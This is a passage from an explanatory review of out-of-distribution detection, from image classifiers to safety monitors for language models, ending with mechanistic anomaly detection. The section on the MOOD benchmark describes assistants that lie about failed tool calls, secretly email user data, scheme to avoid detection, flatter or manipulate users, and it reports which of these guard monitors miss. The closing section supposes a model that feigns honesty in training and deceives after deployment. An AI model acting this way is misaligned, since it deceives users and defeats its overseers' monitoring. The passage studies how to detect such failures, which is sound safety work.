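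A detector that does well on one classifier may fail on another. ASH was among the best detectors on ResNet-50, but *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its average AUROC on a different kind of network, the transformer Swin-T, was 0.45, which is worse than guessing. An operator therefore has to test a detector on the classifier it will protect.

Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on familiar data that included photographs with noise, fog or an unusual artistic style. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10, because they tended to flag the altered photographs too. Such a flag is a useful warning when the classifier mislabels the photograph, and a false alarm otherwise.

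Averages can also hide classes that a detector misses almost completely. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined their best combination, the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, class by class. It missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble its bagels. Good results on natural photographs also don't guarantee that a detector will flag simple artificial images, such as the plain black picture a faulty camera could produce. When they tested another network, ConvNeXt, on black, white and grey pictures, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every one, while the much simpler maximum softmax probability flagged them all. The Mahalanobis distance failed several of these artificial tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers.

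### Familiar classes in the test sets

Some of the measured misses come from faults in the test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half of the sampled photographs in the Places, Species and SSB-easy collections contained an ImageNet class. Some categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other test images happened to include a familiar object, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

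Photographs that also contain familiar objects can make a better classifier look worse. One shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which belong to one. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a miss. The weaker ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector apparently missed contained familiar objects. Removing such photographs lowered the measured miss rates, more for the Mahalanobis distance than for the maximum softmax probability.

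Bitterwolf and colleagues counted a picture as in-distribution if a familiar object appeared anywhere in it. By this rule, 41.6% of the photographs in SSB-hard are contaminated with a familiar class. A detector that followed the rule perfectly would rank the other 58.4% correctly but do no better than chance at separating the contaminated photographs from ordinary ImageNet ones, giving an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. The best detector on EVA02-L scored 0.927, so it must also have ranked most of the contaminated photographs as unfamiliar. It may have responded to the main subject and ignored the background, or to a difference in style. A high score on a contaminated set therefore does not show that a detector recognises the absence of familiar classes.

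OpenOOD still uses SSB-hard as a near set and Textures as a far set. The hand-checked sets are a better guide. On those, EVA02-L's best detectors missed 17% to 19% of varied unfamiliar photographs and 65% of the lookalikes.

### What a classifier does not learn

Cleaner test sets cannot help if the classifier has not learned what distinguishes an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem has no simple fix in *Position*, the conference version of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

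In the longer version, Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because training had not required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

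To measure how much of this information is missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from OOD images by their features, using labelled examples of both. A real detector would not have the OOD examples. They treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, and its shortfall from 1 as irreducible error. They tested it on two other collections and on ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 hand-checked images according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). On the hard sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. The limit is only approximate, and Li and colleagues call it a "proxy". A linear classifier draws a flat boundary, so a method that can draw a curved one might find differences that the oracle misses.

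Actual detectors fell well short of the oracle, and much of the shortfall came from irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, although only a few directions may distinguish a given kind of OOD input. Suppose images have 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar kind of image is shifted by 4 in one of them. The squared distance of familiar images averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so a shift that adds 16 is hard to detect. The AUROC is about 0.77, whereas using the shifted feature alone would raise it above 0.99.

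Li and colleagues tested this by reducing the features to a smaller set of directions, chosen using the OOD images. The reduction raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. An operator who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive therefore cannot choose the directions this way.

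Output-based scores are also limited by the missing features, and they have a second problem because they measure doubt about the label rather than whether the image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several of its classes at once, so the classifier is unsure which label to choose even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. A small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

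When set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors using the maximum softmax probability also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average across 14 classifiers and three OOD collections. Detectors using the maximum logit, entropy or energy each accepted over 60%. A detector that scored images at random would accept 95%.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a test on language. They used BART, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. When they gave it pairs based on image captions, output-based scores accepted 95% to 96% of them as familiar, no better than chance. Missing these may do little harm, because they pose the same task with the same three possible answers. A second unfamiliar set, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, poses a different task. The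 scores missed 83% to 88% of these pairs according to the paper's table, but more than 92% according to its text.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

One remedy is to combine features and outputs, in the hope of detecting images that either alone would miss. Li and colleagues found that this helped some classifiers on Textures but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. A classifier computes its logits from its features, so if a dog has the features of a cat, it will also have the logits of a cat.

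Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on example outliers, improves detection. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.88 to 0.95, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. The loss of accuracy was larger when Li and colleagues repeated the training and tested the classifier on photographs of familiar objects that came from other sources or had added distortions such as blur and snow. Its accuracy on these was more than 10% lower than that of a normally trained classifier. Training a network to have low confidence on a wide range of unusual pictures also lowers its confidence on unusual pictures of familiar objects, such as dogs. The gain in detection also depends on the choice of outliers. Using natural photographs as outliers did not improve detection of handwritten digits.

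Li and colleagues object that the members of an ensemble converge as familiar data accumulate. The same objection applies to Bayesian methods, which keep a range of possible parameter values instead of a single setting. They tested this using a Bayesian last layer on fixed features, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes. As the training set grew, detection worsened and approached that of a single ordinary classifier. It is less certain that this happens with ensembles of whole networks. A linear layer on fixed features has so few parameters that enough data will determine them all. Data constrain a large network far less, so the ensemble's members may continue to make different predictions for inputs unlike those in the training set.

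Larger models and more training data improve detection, but only slowly for near OOD. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, which learned from a vast collection of unlabeled web images. Its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, measured by how far the oracle's AUROC fell short of 100%, was still over 5%. The oracle therefore ranked more than one in twenty pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order. Detectors without access to OOD examples did worse, and output-based scores on DINOv2 missed between 45% and 56% of the OOD images.

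### Why unfamiliar images can have a high density

A density model does not depend on a classifier's features, but it can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, the reverse of what one might expect. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 pixel values in each image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 image.

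Two other types of density model gave the same result. It also appeared with other data, such as handwritten digits shown to a model trained on clothing images, but not always when the datasets were swapped. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect mainly by the averages and variances of the pixel values. For example, suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, with each coordinate varying independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared distance from the centre averages 1,000. Unfamiliar inputs with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 vary less, so they lie closer to the centre, where the density is greater. Their squared distance averages 250. The logarithm of the density falls by half the squared distance, so it is higher for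 the unfamiliar inputs by 375 on average. Images of house numbers, with their plain surfaces, differ from CIFAR-10 images in a similar way.

The centre is the extreme case. It practically never occurs, as in the earlier example with 500 dimensions, yet its density is about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, times that of a typical sample. Typical samples lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 away from it, nearly all between 29.5 and 33.8, and even the closest of a billion would be about 27 away. Similarly, a density model of clothing photographs gave an all-black picture the highest density of any input tested, although the model never generated such a picture.

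In response, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a typicality test, which flags a batch of inputs if its average log density is unusually high or low. The threshold is based on many random batches of held-out familiar data. In the example above, the test would flag both the centre and the inputs with the smaller standard deviation. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and batches of ten images, it flagged every batch of house numbers and only 1% of familiar batches. With batches of two, it flagged 42% of the house-number batches.

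The test fails when a model assigns similar densities to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With the same model, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images. A Glow model trained on photographs of faces assigned such similar densities to faces and CIFAR images that no threshold could separate them.

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that an input can be typical in one respect but not in another. In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the point whose coordinates are all 1 lies exactly √1000 from the centre, so its density is typical and the test accepts it. But its coordinates average 1, whereas the average for nearly all samples is between −0.1 and 0.1. Someone has to decide which properties to test, and that depends on what counts as unfamiliar. Suppose a model has learned the frequencies of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, with dogs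 and cats equally common overall. It will correctly rate a dog of any one breed a hundred times less likely than a cat of any one breed, but that difference doesn't help it detect an aeroplane.

A more accurate density model may even detect fewer unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to a classifier's features, and as they deliberately worsened the fit, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model, a more recent kind of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It failed badly at detecting images from Textures. It could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on them, because a good model of images learns regularities that unfamiliar images share.

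### What pretraining changes

These detectors can still work well for an operator who mainly needs to catch plainly unrelated photographs. EVA02-L's best detectors missed only 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants and 5.8% of OpenImage-O. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that many detectors work better than faulty test sets had suggested. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also found that pretraining on a larger collection often helps, since a network that has learned to distinguish more things has more features for detecting a new one. In their experiments, a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, correctly recognised 92% of the Galápagos fur seals that the detector had accepted.

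EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 0.962 on ImageNet-OOD, apparently above the limit that Li and colleagues measured for DINOv2, but it had also trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, the collection that supplies ImageNet-OOD's images. Li and colleagues observed a jump in detection for other models trained on those labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues, however, found no clear extra benefit for the NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21k. Pretraining may therefore improve detection generally, but a test on classes from the pretraining data cannot show how well a detector handles a kind of object that is new to the whole system.

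Size alone made little difference on the mislabelled ImageNet photographs. DINOv3-7B, with about 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L, had a miss rate of 64.4%, compared with 65.0% for EVA02-L. Models that match pictures to text did somewhat worse at first, with miss rates of 72% to 87%, but an operator can give them a list of unfamiliar classes to compare with the familiar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave SigLIP2, one of the best of these models, the correct names of all 522 unfamiliar classes in the collection. Its miss rate fell from 71.8% to 6.0%, so its features did contain the necessary information.

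However, this result required knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs would arrive, as did the feature directions chosen by Li and colleagues. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried a version that an operator could use, in which a language model listed 20 close lookalikes for each familiar class without any information about the test images. The miss rate for this version was 51.3%. Adding thousands of general dictionary words made almost no difference, because they rarely name close lookalikes, such as a fish that could be mistaken for an electric ray.

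## How reliably are unfamiliar texts and conversations detected?

An object is unfamiliar to an image classifier if it belongs to none of the classes on the classifier's fixed list. A general language model has no such list, and its pretraining text touches on almost every topic a user might raise. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that researchers struggle to find unfamiliar text even for testing a detector. A model also has several sets of training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that even full access would not solve the problem, because statistics over the whole collection would take too much computation and a small sample could easily be biased.

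Researchers therefore measure unfamiliarity against something narrower. Many use the fine-tuning data. By that standard, a cooking recipe is unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned to summarise news, although its pretraining text surely included recipes. Much smaller differences can also cause trouble. Hofmann and colleagues recount an earlier finding that a model fine-tuned on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. Other researchers use a product's stated purpose, so any question about philosophy is OOD for a mathematics tutor. An operator could also compare an input with the situations covered by evaluation, such as the adult doses in the example of the pharmacists' assistant, but none of the detectors described below does so.

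In a conversation, the response may also be novel. Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to install spark plugs without checking them, and the assistant says yes and praises the user's brilliant mind. A detector that reads only prompts would not flag this exchange, because the question is ordinary. A detector that reads responses can flag the flattery, but only after the assistant has written it.

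### Scores for text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how improbable a text of *T* tokens is under the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁))

A high perplexity suggests an unfamiliar text. Because perplexity is computed from an average over all tokens, a single strange token barely changes it in a long text. If every token in a 100-token text has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and lowering one of those probabilities to 0.001 raises it only to 2.13.

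A detector can measure the perplexity of the input or of the model's own output. Hofmann and colleagues tested output perplexity on a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles. Its AUROC for detecting articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* was 0.42, worse than guessing. They point out that one article has many good summaries, so each has a low probability even if the article is familiar. Translation leaves less choice of wording, and output perplexity did about as well as other standard methods on that task.

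A text can also have a low probability just because it contains a rare name. The likelihood ratio corrects for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model, the version that existed before fine-tuning:

*S*(*x*) = log *p*_base(*x*) − log *p*_fine-tuned(*x*)

A rare name lowers the probability under both models, so its effect largely cancels out. Suppose two equally long sentences both have a log probability of −60 under the fine-tuned model, while the base model gives the first −60 and the second −40. Subtracting the fine-tuned value from the base value gives scores of 0 and 20, even though the sentences have identical perplexities under the fine-tuned model. The base model provides an estimate of how unfamiliar text is distributed, which an ordinary density model lacks. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) objects that this method requires running two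 large models and assumes that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. A message in a made-up cipher, for example, might be equally improbable under both models and so look familiar.

Embedding-based scores are the text version of the feature distances used for images. A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The detector usually averages the embeddings across the text and measures how far that average is from the averages for familiar texts, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance.

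Such distances separate topics very well. *Is Fine-Tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) reported that pretrained language models detect text from another domain almost perfectly. Texts from one domain form a compact cluster in a pretrained model's embeddings. Fine-tuning for a task can break up the cluster, and unfamiliar texts may then fall into the gaps. For example, fine-tuning a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones pushes the two groups apart. A tax form, which expresses no opinion, could then land between them, close to the average of all reviews. In a separate test, Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the familiar texts, and nearly every detector they tried distinguished these almost perfectly from texts on philosophy, literature or cooking.

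Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide an anomaly, as averaging over tokens does with perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a detector that compares only averages cannot distinguish them. Their detector, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with several weighted ones and learns from familiar texts which tokens should receive more weight.

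With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar texts, AP-OOD missed an average of 4.7% of unfamiliar texts in the summarisation test, while the best earlier method missed 27.8%. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the miss rate fell from 74% to 13%. For an English-to-French translation model, the average miss rate fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. Even an improved detector may therefore miss most unfamiliar texts if they differ from the familiar ones only in subject or source.

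### New kinds of misbehaviour: the MOOD benchmark

For an assistant that answers questions on any topic, the more important kind of novelty is a new way of misbehaving. Developers usually watch for misbehaviour with a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novelty detectors help a guard model catch kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training examples.

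Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on a deliberately restricted set of conversations, because existing ones are trained on so much data that few known kinds of misbehaviour would be new to them. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, and had a language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model then graded the harm. This produced 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, none of which contained any of seven kinds of misbehaviour. Those seven form the test sets of the benchmark, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"). Pretraining may well have exposed the underlying language models to such behaviour, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training.

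In four of the test sets, the prompts themselves are unusual:

- Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around safety training, for example by putting a harmful request in code.
- In the "missing tools" set, the assistant lies about software tools. In one conversation, a tool returns an error and the assistant announces that the user's gym playlist is ready.
- In the "hidden tool calls" set, the assistant secretly uses a tool for something else, such as emailing the user's data to someone while answering a question about prime numbers.
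- In the "insecure code" set, the assistant writes programs with security holes.

The other three sets have ordinary prompts and unusual responses. In "scheming", the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection. In "extreme sycophancy", the assistant flatters the user lavishly, and in "controlling", it nudges the user towards harmful actions.

To check that the misbehaviour was new, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the data for each set's defining property. It found the property in 93% to 100% of the test conversations and in at most 8% of the training conversations, usually under 1%. They attribute most of the matches in the training data to errors by the checking model.

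They combined the guard's score with a novelty score in a weighted sum:

*S*(*x*) = *S*_guard(*x*) + λ *S*_novelty(*x*)

Here λ is a weight, which they made as large as possible without reducing the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught. They used no OOD conversations to choose it. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model.

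| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
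| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Average of all eight sets | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The guard caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 31% of the new kinds on average. Adding both novelty detectors raised the average for the new kinds to 39%. The paper reports a rise from 39% to 45% (45.7% in one table and 44.8% in another) because its averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Most of the improvement came from catching more jailbreaks and scheming. The combined monitor still missed nearly all the deceptive tool use and insecure code. It caught less than 1% of the missing tools and insecure code cases, fewer than flagging 1% of conversations at random would have caught.

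Feng and colleagues investigated why the detectors failed on these sets. Flattery affects many of the words in a sycophantic response, so it raises the average perplexity. But in the playlist conversation, almost every word is ordinary, and only the combination of an error message with a cheerful report of success is strange. The guard had learned to treat tool calls as safe because those in its training data always succeeded and were always labelled safe. The Mahalanobis distance did best on these sets, but still missed more than 90% of the conversations in each.

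With that distance, average recall on the new kinds was 38.1% using the guard's own features but only 32.1% using those of the pretrained model. Uppaal and colleagues had found the opposite for topics, probably because pretraining gives a model features that separate topics, whereas safety training gives it features that respond to harm. The guard bases its judgement on the features at the last token, and averaging the features over all tokens instead reduced recall to 31.9%, hardly better than the guard alone.

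Other ways of measuring novelty helped less. An ensemble of five guards had an average recall of 29.5%, slightly below that of a single guard, because its members gave almost the same scores. Feng and colleagues had a language model rate how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Adding this rating to the guard's score raised recall to 34.0%.

The paper emphasises that a small guard with novelty detectors can match one 20 times larger without them, but this held for Qwen2.5 and not for Gemma 2. With Qwen2.5, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with detectors had an average recall of 29.9% on the new kinds, compared with 28.5% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. With Gemma 2, the two-billion-parameter guard with detectors reached 27.4%, compared with 32.9% for the 27-billion-parameter guard alone. Adding both detectors to the 27-billion-parameter guard raised its recall by only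 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit it.

An operator could also improve recall by accepting more false alarms. Feng and colleagues give results for other thresholds only as averages over all eight sets. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the Gemma 2 9B guard alone averaged 44.1% recall, nearly as high as the combination's recall at 1%. How much novelty detection helps also depends on the threshold. At a rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised recall by less than two points, from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it by about twelve points, to 56.3%.

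These false alarm rates apply only to familiar conversations. MOOD includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. The guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added. An operator who had tested only familiar conversations would have expected a false alarm rate of 1%.

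Feng and colleagues then added 20 of the Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed the same. This fix needs few examples, but someone must first notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless, and the next unfamiliar language or format may need its own fix. Perplexity is a better compromise for an operator who expects many unfamiliar but harmless inputs. It provided more than half of the improvement in recall with a ninth of the false alarms on Swahili.

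Training on more varied examples is an alternative to novelty detection. For each of the seven kinds of misbehaviour, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the original data plus examples of the other six kinds. These guards had an average recall of 52% on the kind left out, which was higher than the original guard achieved with both novelty detectors. Recall rose from 37% to 82% on scheming and from under 1% to 31% on missing tools, but remained at 2% on insecure code. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of varied training because some of the seven kinds resemble one another, especially the two that involve tools. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied examples help with only some kinds of misbehaviour and that developers should not rely on them alone.

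### Detecting harm without harmful examples: Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues propose detecting harmful text without any harmful training examples. Their detector, T3, learns what safe text looks like from about 40,000 ordinary requests to AI assistants and flags everything else. It uses three separate networks to turn each text into embeddings.

T3 computes four features of a new text for each of its three networks. Two of them use a ball around each reference text, reaching as far as that text's *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. These features are whether the new text lies inside any of the balls, and how many it lies inside. The other two use a ball around the new text, reaching as far as its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other texts in the test. These are whether the ball contains any reference texts, and what share of the reference texts it contains. T3 flags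 a text if its twelve numbers are unusual for safe text. Checking a small language model's output every 20 tokens added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time.

The paper's main results come from collections of offensive social media posts. On two of them, OffensEval and Davidson, it reports false alarm rates of 2.0% and 3.5% when T3 catches 95% of the harmful texts. It gives the best competitor's rates as 75.2% and 61.7%, which belong to the guard model DuoGuard, but its own table includes better competitors. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, had rates of 51.7% and 10.7%. On Davidson, T3's rate is therefore about a third of the best competitor's, not an eighteenth as the comparison with DuoGuard suggests.

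These figures are probably miss rates, another instance of the confusion over FPR@95. The paper defines its measure as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but two of its reported rates don't fit that definition. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, the reported rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 jailbreaks but no whole number of safe prompts. In a test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, the rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the toxic prompts but again no whole number of safe ones. The measure therefore seems to be the share of harmful texts that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, T3 missed 2.0% of the OffensEval posts at a false alarm rate of 5%. That is still a strong result, and the ranking of the detectors is unaffected, but it does not show that T3 raises fewer false alarms.

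This matters most for the over-refusal test, which uses OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and that language models often refuse to answer, along with some toxic prompts. The T3 paper reports rates of 22.2% and 25.2% for two versions of T3, 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for Llama Guard, another guard model. It presents T3's results as a large reduction in over-refusal. But if the figures are miss rates, all the detectors had the same false alarm rate of 5%, and the test did not measure over-refusal. The set-up would be a problem even if they were false alarm rates, because Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, which made dangerous-sounding wording familiar to it. A version fitted to ordinary requests might flag many more of them.

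### Style or harm?

The choice of texts raises a more basic doubt about T3. In the main tests, the safe texts were requests to an assistant, while the harmful ones were mostly internet posts and comments. A detector that only recognised the style of social-media posts would score well, because the tests included no harmless posts for it to flag by mistake.

T3 did much worse when the harmful texts were also requests to an assistant. If the reported figures are again miss rates, it missed 16% to 17% of the harmful requests in one collection, AdvBench, and 45% to 88% in five others. On XSTest, one of those five, T3's two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68, while DuoGuard, which was trained on labelled harmful examples, reached 0.84.

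Ganguly and colleagues also tested safe and harmful texts from the same source, HH-RLHF, treating the responses human raters preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. The researchers say this is because the preferred responses also contain plenty of profanity and often differ from the rejected ones by only a few words. That explanation is reasonable, so the test cannot settle whether T3 responds to style or to harm.

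The test with 46 jailbreaks is some evidence that T3 works. A method called HILL had rewritten harmful requests as innocent-sounding questions from a student, and T3 apparently missed only two of the 46. But because HILL produced all of them, they may share a distinctive style.

T3 also had AUROCs above 0.99 on texts that break rules about programming or human resources, and about 0.98 on toxic texts in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues infer that harmful content deviates from ordinary text in a similar way across subjects and languages. To support this, they would have needed to test T3 on harmless texts on the same subjects and in the same languages. The safe texts in the human-resources test were general requests, so T3 could have succeeded by recognising the subject. This comparison matters because a distance-based detector flagged almost all of the Swahili conversations in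 MOOD, although they were harmless.

T3 may also benefit from receiving many harmful texts at once, because two of its features depend on the other texts in the test. If these include thousands of offensive posts, each post's nearest neighbours are other offensive posts. The ball that reaches them is then small and contains few or no reference texts, which marks the post as unusual. In everyday use, a single offensive message might arrive among ordinary requests. The ball around it would have to reach those requests, and would then contain about as many reference texts as the ball around any ordinary request. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two features, the miss rate rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four test sets. An operator who checks messages one at a time should expect miss rates closer to the higher range.

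### Hallucination as an OOD problem

A cat-or-dog classifier that labels an aeroplane "dog" has in a sense made up an answer. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues compare this to hallucination, in which a language model gives a false answer as if it were true. They treat the choice of each token as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class, and apply two OOD scores designed for image classifiers.

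The score that usually did better measures how close the model came to choosing a different token. For the most probable token *a* and an alternative *b*, the distance is

*D* = (*f*ₐ − *f*_b) / ‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖

where *f* is a token's logit and *w* the list of weights that the last layer uses for it. *D* is how far the features would have to move before the two tokens tied. If the logits differ by 3 and the weights by a distance of 2, *D* is 1.5. The detector divides each distance by the distance of the features from the centre of the training data, averages the results over many alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer, and flags answers with a low average. The training data were not available for computing the centre, so Liu, Pourreza and colleagues derived a substitute from the model's weights.

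In tests on two models and three sets of reasoning questions, the method separated wrong answers from right ones with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. The advantage can shrink when answers are only a few words long. Like other scores based on a classifier's output, this one measures doubt about the answer, which can also arise with a familiar kind of school arithmetic problem.

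## Can a model's internal activity show that it is behaving abnormally?

The detectors in MOOD missed nearly all the conversations in which an assistant misused its tools or lied about them, partly because almost every word was ordinary. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an alternative that flags cases in which a model produces its output for a different reason, meaning through a different internal computation, than it did on trusted data, even if the input and output both look normal. MOOD's Mahalanobis distance also used internal features, but they came from the guard model that read the conversation, not the assistant that wrote it.

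### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has represented internally. In Christiano's example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there. But the model predicts only the camera images, which look the same if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras.

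The owner first collects situations in which the diamond appears to stay and really does stay. The owner then explains why the model predicts such a specific pattern in those situations: millions of pixels that form a diamond, matching views from every angle, and an object that does not change from frame to frame. The explanation may refer only to the model's weights and inputs, so it cannot rely on the fact that developers trained the model to match reality. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera in a new situation, the owner checks whether this explanation still applies.

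Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The usual explanation for the unchanged picture, that the arrangement of atoms is stable, no longer holds. The picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. If the thief instead tampers with the cameras, the explanation fails because they no longer capture light from the diamond. Christiano argues that even if the fake were accurate to the last atom, the picture would stay the same for a different reason than usual. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them, but here a huge disturbance happened to recreate the same arrangement.

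More generally, let *f*(*x*) be some property of the model's output, such as whether the predicted images show the diamond, and let *E*[*f*] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input *x*\*, the task is to find how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − *E*[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on trusted inputs. An unfamiliar input is not necessarily anomalous in this sense, since the model may process it in the usual way. The model may also process an ordinary input in an unusual way.

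Christiano hopes the method could also catch a model that only pretends to be honest. Suppose a model that predicts videos has a hidden goal. During training, it always decides to answer honestly because it would not survive otherwise, so its predictions vary with its beliefs about the scene. After deployment, it gives false predictions when they serve its goal, so its predictions vary with what a false answer would achieve. The same parts of the network may be active in both cases, but the explanation for its predictions differs.

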